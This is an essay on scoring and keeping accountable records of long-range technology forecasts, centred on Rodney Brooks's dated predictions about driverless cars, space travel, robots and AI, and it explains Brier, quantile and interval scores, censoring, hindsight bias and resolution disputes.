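Grace (2025) argues in *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys of AI researchers, that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. The courier firm that does nothing is acting as though the chance of early robots is below 10%. Grace doesn't claim that the researchers' figures are reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

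*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments in which national security professionals became more overconfident when they had to state probabilities as numbers, especially those who were least accurate. This is a reason for forecasters to practise on questions that resolve quickly. Forecasters who use vague words may be just as overconfident, but they leave no record that would show it. Professionals who read numerical probabilities, rather than producing them, became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather information, contrary to the fear that numbers would make them reckless.

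General readers may find "no earlier than 2028" easier to follow than a percentage, but the evidence that numbers put people off is weak. AI Impacts summarises research on public trust as showing that it is fine to express uncertainty numerically, and that people respond by becoming less confident in the figure, as they should. That research concerned facts and statistics, so it may not fully apply to forecasts.

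People also misread percentages. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had instead asked what share of the panel would eventually choose that description. A reader compared the summary with the question, objected, and got the summary corrected. By contrast, Michael's reading of NET 2028 is still on Brooks's page, above a reply about the online course.

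## Scoring a bracket with numbers

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, reported that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts had been correct. That spring he had divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and forecast, usually twice a day, whether each would have tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) puts his overall accuracy at 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

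Finley did have some skill, but the count didn't show it. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, and he had forecast 28 of them. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure that November: the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, minus the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm. Finley scores 55% minus 3%, or 52%, while someone who always says "no tornado" scores zero.

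A tally of correct NETs has the same fault as Finley's percentage. A NET is correct no matter how long after its date the event happens, so a forecaster can score well by choosing dates that are safely early. "NET 2019" for a human colony on Mars would have been correct but uninformative.

### The status quo forecaster

Suppose we compare Brooks with a status quo forecaster, who answers "not by then" for every event and date. The two agree wherever Brooks wrote a NET or a NIML, so they get the same grade there. Their grades can differ only on the BY dates.

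By July 2026 Brooks had graded 34 dates, only eight of them BYs. By his own grading, he got six of the eight right. The rival got the other two, because no second company launched a crew by 2022 and frequent suborbital tourist flights will not have begun by the end of 2026. Two of Brooks's six successes were rocket launches. The other four were about what people would say or think about AI, and the deadline for one of those had passed before he published. That is a small lead for a list of 53 dates, about four-fifths of which come true if nothing happens.

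A harder baseline to beat uses probabilities. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen for four years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81%. Someone who knew only the 5% figure could make a NET prediction ruling out those four years and be right about four times in five. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with dates counted from the start of 2018.

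| Chance of the event each year | NET 2019 | NET 2022 | NET 2028 | NET 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 60% | 21% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 11% | 0.1% |

The table shows why a correct "NET 2028" deserves almost no credit if the event had a 1% chance of happening each year, but a great deal if it had a 20% chance. The table assumes that this chance is constant, whereas for real technologies it usually rises as the engineering matures.

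### Lanes and garages that nobody was building

Brooks came across this problem in his own list. By January 2022, his limit on the freeway lane for driverless cars (NET 2021) had held, and his limit on a profitable garage where cars park themselves (NET 2023) looked likely to hold. But nobody was building either, and Brooks wondered whether he deserved credit for these predictions.

Both ideas were plausible. In 1997 an American consortium was working on automated highways, with equipment in the road to help the cars. Brooks says such projects disappeared once companies believed that cars would soon drive themselves without help. He had picked the left lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley, and by 2022 builders were turning it into an ordinary toll lane. He had expected the work to take engineers several years, but his NETs came true because they never started it, which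 he hadn't considered.

Brooks deserves very little credit for these two predictions. If nobody is working on something, its chance of appearing in a given year might be 0.5%. On that assumption, the lane prediction had a 98.5% chance of coming true and the garage prediction 97.5%. His NET 2027 for electric cars reaching 30% of American sales was riskier. Critics cited it as proof that he was a pessimist, and he conceded in 2022 that the event might come a little before 2027. A NET that holds deserves more credit if informed people expected it to fail.

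His remedy was the pale blue grade, which he gave to the lane prediction only a year after its date. The idea is sound, because a lower limit decades before the event is of little help in predicting when it will happen. But he never specified how long the delay must be for a green date to become pale blue, and the grade is the same whether the delay is one year or thirty. A numerical score can increase the penalty as the delay grows.

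### The Brier score

The simplest score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A NET stated with confidence *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if it holds and *p*² if it fails.

Brooks didn't attach a confidence to his dates, so the table shows scores for three possible confidence levels. The last column gives the average score for someone who privately believes that the NET has a 90% chance of holding.

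| Stated confidence | Score if the NET holds | Score if it fails | Average, if the true belief is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely expects the best score by saying 90%. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, show that the average score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the true one, plus a constant that reflects how unpredictable the event is. The forecaster can reduce only the gap, which is zero when the stated probability is right. If the true probability is 90%, the constant is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Saying 99% adds 0.09², or 0.0081, and saying 70% adds 0.2², or 0.04.

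Some natural-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square. Someone with a 90% belief would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 90% and 0.10 for saying 100%, so they would do better to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same effect in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve whose width they could adjust, starting from the spread among five runs of a weather model. That spread was too small, as the typical error was about one and a half times as large. Four proper scores were best when the curve was 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as the original spread. Two improper scores were best when it was a twentieth as wide or less, which would have made the forecasts far too confident.

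The Brier score also allows a fair comparison between a sceptic and the status quo forecaster. Suppose the status quo forecaster gives the four-year NET an 81% chance of holding and the sceptic gives it 99%. If the NET holds, the sceptic's score is better by about 0.04. If it fails, the sceptic's score is worse by about 0.32. The sceptic scores better on average only if such NETs hold more than 90% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Brooks said he was "100% sure" of his NETs. Taken literally, that forecast would score a perfect 0 for each success and the worst possible score, 1, for each failure.

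Weather forecasters often express the comparison as a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the rival, and negative for one who does worse. Finley made 95 errors, and forecasting "no tornado" every time would have resulted in 51. If every error counts equally, his skill score is 1 − 95/51, or −0.86. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when they are based on a proper score, although for the Brier score the benefit of hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. They add that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both forecast the same events. A low Brier score for Brooks's list therefore would not show that he forecast better than someone who chose harder questions.

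### A NET as a quantile

The Brier score ignores how far wrong a date was. A forecast of NET 2032 gets the same penalty whether the event happens in December 2031 or in 2019, and it gets full marks however long after 2032 the event happens. To account for the size of the error, a grader can treat the date itself as the forecast.

For someone who is 90% sure of NET 2032, that year is the 10% quantile, the date before which the event has a 10% chance of happening. The quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss, scores such a date. Let *t* be the level (here 0.1), *q* the stated year and *x* the year of the event:

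- if the event happens in the stated year or later, the loss is *t*(*x* − *q*);
- if the event happens earlier, the loss is (1 − *t*)(*q* − *x*).

At the 10% level, each year that the event falls after the predicted date adds 0.1 to the loss, and each year that it falls before adds 0.9. Brooks predicted NET 2032 for driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in a major city, an event that a lenient grader would date to 2024. The table gives the loss for 2024 and two later years, at three levels of confidence.

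| Year of the event | 70% sure (*t* = 0.3) | 90% sure (*t* = 0.1) | 99% sure (*t* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 7.92 |
| 2034 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

In the middle column, the penalty is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for an event eight years early and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 for one eighteen years late. The penalty per year is larger for an early event because the forecaster claimed to be 90% sure that it wouldn't happen. The score also penalizes late events, so a forecaster can't get a perfect score by naming a date that is far too early. If the event comes in 2050, the penalty is 1.8 for NET 2032 and 3.1 for NET 2019.

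The loss gives forecasters a reason to name honest dates. Suppose a forecaster considers moving the date from 2032 to 2033. The move lowers the loss by 0.1 if the event happens in 2033 or later, and raises it by 0.9 if the event happens before 2033. On average, the move lowers the loss only if the chance of an event before 2033 is below 10%. The forecaster should therefore keep moving the date later until there is a 10% chance that the event happens before it, which is the date that a person who says "90% sure" ought to name.

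If an event has a steady 5% chance of happening each year from 2018, a forecaster can be 90% sure that it will happen no earlier than (NET) 2020, because the chance of it happening in the first two years is 9.75%. A sceptic who is 90% sure of NET 2032 must put the yearly chance at about 0.75%. Readers can use this calculation to check whether a confident-sounding date is plausible.

A grader could also use a scale other than calendar years. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the rule stays proper on any scale that never falls as time passes. One option is the logarithm of the waiting time, which gives a five-year error more weight in a short forecast than in a long one. Counting from 2018, the penalty on NET 2032 for an event in 2024 would then be about nine times the penalty for an event in 2050, compared with four times on the calendar scale. The grader should choose the scale before knowing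 the results, since the choice can change who wins.

### Scoring a window

A window has two dates, and a good score should reward it for being narrow as well as for containing the event. The interval score of Gneiting and Raftery does both. They write it as a reward, but with the sign reversed, so that lower is better, it has three parts:

- the width of the window;
- if the event comes before the window, 2/*a* for each year it is early;
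- if the event comes after the window, 2/*a* for each year it is late.

Here *a* is the chance the forecaster gives to the event falling outside the window, split equally between the two sides. For an 80% window *a* is 0.2, so each year by which the event misses the window adds a penalty of 10.

Brooks's window for the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning was NET 2023, BY 2027. Read as an 80% window, it has a width of 2027 − 2023 = 4. He dated the event to 2023, which is inside the window, so the score is 4 (lower is better). If he had dated it to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the score would have been 4 + 10 = 14. A strict grader who decided that language models are still deep learning, and that the real successor arrived in 2030, would give 4 + 30 = 34. A cautious window from 2018 to 2049 would have contained all three years, but its width alone would have given it a score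 of 31.

The penalties depend heavily on the assumed confidence. If Brooks meant the window to have only a 50% chance of containing the event, the penalty for each year outside it is 4 instead of 10, and the three scores become 4, 8 and 16.

Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation that shows why a grader needs to combine width with misses. They compared three methods of producing 95% windows, each on 100,000 forecasts. Each method's windows contained the true value about 95% of the time, so counting successes couldn't separate the methods. The method with the narrowest windows, averaging 3.79 units, made them narrow when the outcome was hardest to predict, and its average interval score was 10.64. A method with slightly wider windows, averaging 4.00 units, had the best score, 9.55 (lower is better).

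The interval score is the sum of the two dates' quantile losses, multiplied by 2/*a*. A grader can therefore score each date with its own quantile loss, which helps when a forecaster is less sure of one date than the other. Brooks wrote "BY 2040 (I hope!)" for dexterous robot hands, which suggests that he was less sure of the upper limit than of the lower one. A forecaster in that position could state 90% for the NET and 60% for the BY.

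### Events that have not happened yet

Calculating the quantile loss requires the year of the event, but most events on Brooks's list haven't happened yet, and some may never happen. If driverless cars never get their own freeway lane, *x* is infinite and so is the loss, whatever date was predicted.

Medical statisticians face the same gap when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that each of those patients' time of death is later than the last observation. The 2023 paper *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* calls such records "right censored".

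*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution that works well for date brackets. The grader fixes a review date and, for both the forecast and the event, replaces any later date with the review date. The grader then applies the ordinary quantile loss to the two capped dates. The table uses reviews on 1 January of three different years and treats every "no earlier than" (NET) forecast as 90% sure.

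| Prediction | What happens | Loss at 2027 review | Loss at 2032 review | Loss at 2050 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane, NET 2021 | No lane by 2050 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Mars colony, NET 2036 | No colony by 2050 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Taxi with free choice of stops, NET 2032 | Arrives in 2024 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| The same taxi prediction | No such taxi by 2050 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

In 2027 the freeway lane is at least six years later than its NET, so the loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and it grows by 0.1 a year until a lane opens. Like Brooks's pale blue grade, this marks long delays, but nobody has to decide when a delay has gone on too long. The Mars colony scores 0 in 2027 because its date is still in the future and the colony has not been founded.

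NET 2036 and NET 2136 would both score 0 in 2027, because nothing observed by then could distinguish them, so that zero doesn't count as a success. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where two years of observation can't test a forecast of five-year survival without further assumptions.

The grader has to choose the review date without regard to the results, because a review held just after a run of successes will overstate the forecaster's accuracy. A fixed annual date, such as Brooks's 1 January, avoids this.

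Filling the gap with the forecaster's own expectations is also risky. Brooks does roughly this when he marks an open NET correct because he is sure the event won't come in time. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores that fill in missing outcomes using probabilities from the forecast being scored. They simulated four situations in which they knew the true probabilities, and used each score to rank five forecasts, one of which was exactly right. One of these scores ranked the right forecast second in three of the four situations, and three others ranked it last in one. Their own scores, which never use the forecast to fill the gap, ranked it first in all four.

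The Brier score needs a different rule, because a NET has no yes-or-no result until its date arrives or the event happens. If every prediction settled so far were scored, NETs whose dates are still ahead would contribute only failures, as in a plain tally. Kvamme and Borgan found a similar distortion in data from KKBox, a music-streaming service. Models that left out customers whose records ended too soon were bound to overestimate cancellations, yet they sometimes scored better on a standard version of the Brier score. Their remedy is to include a case only if its planned observation period reaches the scoring date, regardless of what happens before then. Under that rule, every NET 2032 prediction enters the Brier score in 2032, including any that failed earlier.

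### Guessed levels, linked entries and small numbers

All the scores above for Brooks's dates rest on confidence levels that he didn't state, so a grader who supplies them afterwards can choose them to favor a result. Suppose that one of the 24 NETs that Brooks has graded so far fails. The average Brier score is 0.042 if the grader assumes 100% confidence in each, 0.040 at 95% and 0.043 at 90%, so the assumption hardly matters. If two fail, the scores are 0.083, 0.078 and 0.077, and 90% goes from the worst assumption to the best. A single disputed event, such as the San Francisco taxi service, can therefore decide whether the forecaster scores better with an assumed confidence of 100% or 90%.

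Assuming the same confidence level for the whole list is also unrealistic, since Brooks was plainly surer about the Hyperloop than about cargo on Mars. Giving each entry its own level would be more realistic, but the grader would have to infer it from a few words of commentary, already knowing the outcomes of many of the events. The safest approach is to try several assumed levels and report a conclusion only if it holds under all of them.

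Many entries also succeed or fail together. Driverless taxis can't reach 50 cities before they reach ten. Four of the space entries depend on the large rocket that SpaceX now calls Starship: cargo on Mars, people using that cargo, a permanent colony, and passenger flights between cities on Earth. Brooks noted in January 2026 that the rocket had taken a long time to reach orbit. That delay makes all four predictions more likely to hold, so a grader who counts four successes is mostly counting the same fact four times.

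Links like these reduce how much we can learn from the list. If every pair among 24 results had a correlation of 0.3, they would measure the forecaster's success rate about as precisely as three independent predictions. Nobody knows the real correlation for Brooks's list, but it is unlikely to be zero, because 19 of the 53 dates are about cars, most of them driverless.

Even 24 independent predictions would give only a rough answer. With one failure among them, the observed success rate is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 79% to 99.9%. A forecaster with a true success rate of 80% and one with a true rate of 99% could both have produced that record. To measure a true rate of 90% to within three percentage points, a grader would need about 380 independent predictions with the same stated confidence.

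Even a few dozen predictions can expose gross overconfidence. Someone might claim to be 99% sure of each of 24 unrelated dates. If that confidence were justified, three or more would fail less than 0.2% of the time.

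## Keeping the record and grading it

To score a forecast fairly years later, a reader needs its original wording, its publication date, the forecaster's reasons and a note of every change since. It also helps to know which predictions the forecaster considered but left out, because leaving out doubtful predictions beforehand improves a record as much as deleting the failures afterwards.

Brooks has kept most of this. He left the 2018 post unedited and has reviewed it every January, even in years when he had only "a boring update". He dated each new comment and for five years kept the old ones beside it, so readers of the 2023 tables can see how he changed his mind about a single prediction. He has also admitted errors that nobody else could have proved, such as the one about venture capitalists.

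The reasons behind a prediction are worth keeping because they can reveal a mistake that the date alone doesn't show. In 2018, Brooks predicted a care robot for the elderly no earlier than 2028. He added that robots for single tasks might arrive sooner, and that "soon the houses of the elderly will be cluttered with too many robots". By July 2026, he knew of no reliable demonstration of even one such task. The prediction will probably prove correct, but he seems to have expected much more progress in the meantime.

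These reasons are getting harder to find. In January 2024, Brooks removed the first five years of comments from his tables. In January 2026, he promised to collect all his comments on past dates in an archive post. But the shortened tables he published that July contain neither the later comments nor the 2018 reasons. Anyone who wants the full history of a prediction has to piece it together from several old posts.

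### The taxi date that changed

In the 2018 post, Brooks predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major American city would arrive no earlier than (NET) 2022. He repeated that date in the scorecards of 2019, 2020 and 2021, but in January 2022 he printed NET 2021 instead. NET 2021 appears again in the scorecards of 2023 and January 2026, and in the tables of July 2026, which Brooks introduced as having "the original predictions with their original dates".

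Brooks never mentions the change. In January 2025, he wrote that he had not changed any text in the first three columns since 2018, and he repeated this a year later, although the date is in the second column.

It was probably a slip. Brooks marked the entry correct in January 2022, when NET 2022 came due. If he had believed the date was NET 2021, he would have graded it a year earlier, as he did with the freeway lane for driverless cars. That entry is two rows higher in the same table and was dated NET 2021, so he may have copied its year by mistake.

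The grade in 2022 would have been the same under either date. By Brooks's definition, no driverless service had started before 2022, so both dates held. A critic who counts Waymo's service in Chandler, which opened to the public in October 2020, would say both dates failed. The two dates give different results only if the event happened during 2021.

Still, the change makes the prediction safer, because NET 2021 rules out one year fewer. A forecaster who wanted to improve his record would make this kind of edit. Brooks probably didn't have that motive, but a short note would have spared readers from having to work that out. He did disclose a much smaller change in the first review, where he said he had fixed a typo in the entry about taxis in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village. That correction was in the first column, so his later claim about unchanged text was already slightly wrong.

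Other parts of the scorecards are out of date because Brooks copied them from year to year. In January 2021, he admitted his first error in the table on AI, but the colour key higher up the page still read "No Tomato dates yet" (Tomato is his name for the red). His chart of car executives' predictions listed 21 in January 2021, 23 in 2022 and 20 in 2026, and he didn't explain the changes. They don't affect his conclusion, because every prediction that had come due had failed, but a forecaster who compares himself with rivals should keep their record unchanged as well as his own.

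A list of changes at the top of each scorecard would have revealed most of this. So would a copy that the author can't edit, provided someone compared it with the current version. Brooks expected in 2018 that copies would "live on elsewhere in cyberspace", and services such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine do store dated copies of web pages.

### What forecasters remember

A forecaster with no written record has to rely on memory, which changes once the outcome is known. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the students to recall those probabilities and to say which events had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth reported in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) that the students generally remembered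 their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not. The distortion was greater after several months than after two weeks.

Brooks's record seems to contain an example. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he now thinks it was large language models. In January 2026, he recalled saying that "the key paper for its success had already been written". He identified that paper as *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer in 2017.

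In 2018, Brooks wrote that somebody was already working on the next big thing and that "there are already published papers about it". A reader of the first review asked which papers he meant. Brooks replied that nobody could predict which line of research would succeed, and added, "I guarantee it will not come from just one single publication." He deserves credit for correctly predicting that the work had already begun. But eight years later he remembered his prediction as more specific than it was, in a way that matched what we now know about transformers. Readers can see the difference only because he left the original page unchanged.

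Brooks's dated comments on electric cars also show that the critics who called his NET 2027 too pessimistic once had a case. In January 2023, after a year of rapid growth, he calculated that if sales kept growing by 50% a year, electric cars would reach 30% of American sales in 2026, which would have proved him wrong. He thought 2026, 2027 and 2028 were all plausible. The share is now so far below 30% that, without those comments, the critics would seem never to have had a case.

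Hindsight also affects outside graders. In another experiment published in 1975, Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who had been told nothing did. A grader in 2026 has the same problem when judging how bold a 2018 prediction was, so opinions from 2018 are better evidence than the grader's own sense of what was obvious.

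### Predictions that never reached the list

Brooks nearly included in his list a date by which Bitcoin would fall to $200. It traded for as much as $14,377 on 31 December 2017, the day before he published the list, and he thought the price was insane. He left the prediction out because the market made no sense to him and he had no expertise in it. Eight years later, under the heading "What I Nearly Got Wrong", he called this "a wise decision".

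Brooks has consistently kept to subjects he knows, as a forecaster should. When a reader complained that the list had nothing on energy, he answered that he wrote only about fields in which he felt he had some expertise. His results are therefore evidence of how well he predicts when he feels sure enough to publish, and they may be poor evidence about his opinions on other subjects. If he had put Bitcoin on the list with a deadline that has since passed, he would have had another failed BY.

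Readers seldom hear about predictions that a forecaster considered but left out, and Brooks left out others. He told a commenter in January 2018 that he had considered an entry on dexterity at the level of a dog. In 2021, he wrote that "out of emotion" he had wanted to make more predictions against the prevailing view, but had published only one, the failed prediction about venture capitalists. He didn't say what the others were.

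In January 2020, Brooks wrote that he was worried one of his predictions might prove too pessimistic, but he wouldn't name it, "as perhaps I will turn out to be right after all". A year later, he graded the venture capitalist entry red. If he had that entry in mind, he deserves credit for spotting his mistake in advance, but nobody can tell because he didn't name it.

Predictions can also enter a record selectively. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat all of them at the end of that year. There were none, and Brooks was still celebrating in 2022, under a heading that described gloating as "an irresistible sin". He says he sometimes adds side predictions to his reviews, but he keeps no table of them, so the successful ones are more likely to come up again.

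### Tetlock's excuses

A forecaster with a complete record of their predictions can still explain away a failure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over about two decades, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he described how they explained their failures. Some blamed an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen. Others argued that they had been nearly right. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the coup of August 1991 had come close to saving it. A third group said they had been wrong only about the timing.

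Experts whose predictions had failed agreed with such arguments more than experts whose predictions had come true. Tetlock also tested whether the experts changed their minds enough. Before the outcome was known, he had asked them how likely it would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. By the rules of probability, those answers determine how much confidence an expert should lose after a failure, and the experts who were wrong typically lost much less.

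Any of these excuses may be true, and the coup might have succeeded. The experts' mistake was that they defended their failed predictions this way but rarely said that their correct ones had nearly been wrong. Brooks does better, since he called himself lucky with the date for language models.

The table shows how a date limit affects each excuse. The last two rows cover other defences that a forecaster might try.

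| Excuse | What a forecaster might say | Does a date limit block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | "The pandemic delayed it" | Yes, unless the forecaster wrote in an exception beforehand |
| Nearly right | "They were only weeks away" | Yes, although a score based on distance would give partial credit |
| Only the timing was off | "It will still happen" | Yes, because the timing is the claim |
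| Bad luck | "I always knew there was a chance" | No, because the limit doesn't include a probability |
| Not the real thing | "That doesn't count as driverless" | No, because this depends on how the forecaster defined the event |

A date limit is most useful against the excuse that a prediction was right but its timing was off. "Robots will soon do most housework" can stay nearly true for decades, but "by 2027" can't. However, if an event happens before a sceptic's "no earlier than" date, a sceptic who gave no probability can still claim to have been only 60% sure.

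### Covid and other shocks

In January 2021, Brooks anticipated that optimists would blame Covid for their missed dates. "No, I will not let you play that game," he wrote. If forecasters could blame a pandemic, he argued, they could also blame engineering that was harder than they expected or customers who didn't like the product. He thought something unexpected always gets in the way and the optimists had left too little room for it. His own predictions, he wrote, were "precisely about the unexpected having bigger impact" than others expected.

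This is the right rule for grading, because a forecaster who gives a date has to allow for everything that might happen before it, including pandemics. But the rule does little harm to Brooks's record, since about four-fifths of his dates come true if the event never happens, and a shock that delays a technology can only help those. In July 2026, Brooks acknowledged that outside events "usually" delay new technologies, although a bad enough one, such as a war, can speed them up.

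Covid seems to have helped Brooks very little. The limit on paying suborbital passengers (NET 2020) expired before the pandemic began, nobody was building the freeway lane, and SpaceX launched its astronauts during the pandemic. The taxi prediction, which came due in January 2022, is the most likely to have benefited, because Waymo suspended its rides in Chandler for several months in 2020. But Brooks refused to count the service when it reopened, so an earlier opening probably wouldn't have changed his grade.

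Electric cars are a clearer case. When it still looked possible for them to reach 30% of sales in 2026, Brooks wrote that "any small perturbance" would rule that year out. Congress then ended the federal tax credit, and tariffs disrupted supply chains. His NET was already on course to succeed because electric cars' share of sales had stalled in 2024, but these events made it much safer. He predicted the delay but not its causes, which is enough for a green mark but is weaker evidence that he understands how fast people adopt new cars.

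One of Brooks's predictions also failed after an unexpected event. He expected suborbital tourist flights more often than once a week by 2026. Blue Origin seemed to have a small chance of reaching that rate until NASA opened up the contract to land its next astronauts on the Moon. The company then paused its tourist flights for two years to compete. Brooks followed his own rule and wrote, "It turns out that I was too optimistic." But a few paragraphs earlier, he had said that unexpected events guaranteed that this prediction and another "were correct". The correct grade is the one in the body of the post, not the one in the introduction.

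### Who should decide

Brooks makes, interprets and grades his own predictions. This has advantages, because he knows what he meant, he follows all three fields closely, and few outsiders would do the work for eight years. He has sometimes been harder on himself than a stranger would be. But an outsider would probably have marked several entries differently, including the one about the popular press declaring deep learning over, and nobody has the authority to overrule him.

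Press coverage doesn't provide that check. Hiltzik told Los Angeles Times readers in January 2024 that Brooks was "here to put it all in perspective". Blog readers can be more demanding. On Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author also grades his own predictions, one commenter pointed out that two companies were already selling suborbital flights. The commenter added that another prediction, that at least 350,000 Americans would regularly talk to an AI they considered a romantic companion, might already be true, because one app claimed two million active users. Such comments are free and can catch factual mistakes, but the author can ignore them.

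In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, a Hacker News discussion of Brooks's 2025 scorecard, the first commenter said that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on an outside platform, such as Metaculus or Polymarket. Another was glad that Polymarket could "put actual goal posts in place". These sites publish resolution criteria before the outcome and take the decision away from the forecaster, but they differ in who makes it. On Metaculus, staff normally resolve questions and can annul one so that nobody gets a score. On Manifold, the question's writer usually resolves it, and moderators can step in.

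Polymarket, where people bet real money, has had the most public disputes. In 2025, it relied on a system called UMA to settle bets. Someone proposed an answer and put down a deposit, and others had a short time to challenge the answer. If the challenges continued, holders of UMA's digital tokens voted on it. Voters could have money on the outcome, so they weren't necessarily neutral.

Several of the disputes were over questions with a deadline. One was whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. The voters decided in March that it had, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that users hadn't expected the result, but refused refunds. Another was whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in June in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news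 outlets called a suit. Users bet more than $200 million on the question, and the voters decided that the outfit wasn't a suit.

In August 2025, UMA restricted the right to propose answers to a list of approved users. This can reduce careless proposals, but it can't clarify ambiguous wording. In January 2026, American forces seized President Maduro in Venezuela, and people who had bet on an invasion by the end of the month expected to be paid. Polymarket said the raid didn't qualify because the rules required an offensive intended to take control of territory.

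With an outside judge, people may still argue about what happened, but the forecaster no longer decides who is right. People who vote on the outcome may have bet on it. Naming one person with no stake in the result, who agrees to the wording beforehand and publishes reasons, would avoid that conflict of interest. For a prediction dated 2050, the forecaster would also need to name a successor, because the judge might die or the platform might close.

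Annulling disputed questions favours anyone who mostly makes "no earlier than" (NET) predictions. If nothing resembling a driverless taxi exists before the stated date, nobody disputes the NET, and it counts as a success. A dispute begins only when something like the event has arrived early, which is when the NET may have failed. Annulling disputed entries therefore removes possible failures and keeps all the easy successes. A judge who annuls an entry should publish two totals, one with the entry left out and one with it counted as wrong.

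## A template for accountable AI forecasts

Brooks published his dates and reviews them on a fixed day each year. For some technologies, he dated several stages of development instead of a single event. AI forecasters should adopt all three practices. They should also state probabilities and decide in advance how someone else can grade the result.

Brooks's forecast for a home robot shows why it helps to date each stage separately. He dated a laboratory demonstration NET 2026, an expensive product NET 2030 and an affordable one NET 2035. A demonstration can succeed with its makers there to help, but a product has to work for strangers, and an affordable product also has to be cheap to build. Someone who gives a single date for "home robots" can decide afterwards which of these they meant. Brooks argued in January 2026 that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at very different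 speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same.

Stages also give readers something to check early. By July 2026, no laboratory had demonstrated such a robot. According to Brooks, the "homes" in publicity films were sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. The lack of a demonstration would tell readers more if he had also predicted the gap between stages. His dates are four and five years apart, but they are lower limits, so they don't commit him to any gap. If he had written "an expensive product will come at least four years after the first demonstration", the lack of a demonstration in July 2026 would already have implied no product before July 2030.

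A forecaster should give the probability of the event by at least two dates, because a 3% chance before 2030 is compatible with either a 10% or a 90% chance by 2040. The forecaster should also state the chance that the event never happens. "Never" needs a cutoff date too, such as the end of 2100, or nobody could settle the forecast. The forecast should also name a judge, a baseline to beat, and written criteria for grading, with examples of what does and doesn't count.

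*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the two-page terms of a public wager, shows why the examples matter. The bet is on whether American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. An economy recovering from a deep slump might grow that fast without AI, so the terms measure growth from the previous peak. They also count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

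### Robot hands, rewritten

Brooks gave "Dexterous robot hands generally available" the dates NET 2030 and BY 2040. The table shows this entry rewritten in full. The probabilities are not Brooks's and are invented to show the format.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Any American business can buy a robot hand that passes the test, at a published price, and receive it within six months |
| Test | In an unfamiliar room, the hand picks a coin off a table, finds a key in a bag by touch, buttons a shirt, and holds four screws while putting them down one at a time. It succeeds at each task in nine attempts out of ten, taking at most three times as long as a typical adult |
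| Counts | A hand with only three fingers; a hand on a wheeled robot |
| Doesn't count | A suction cup; a set of grippers that the robot swaps between tasks; a hand that a person controls remotely; a product that the maker sells only to chosen partners |
| Probability of the event (invented) | 3% before 2030, 25% by the end of 2035, 60% by the end of 2040 |
| Probability of a laboratory hand that passes the test (invented) | 15% before 2030, 55% by the end of 2035, 80% by the end of 2040 |
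| Never, meaning not by the end of 2100 (invented) | 5% for the product, 2% for the laboratory hand |
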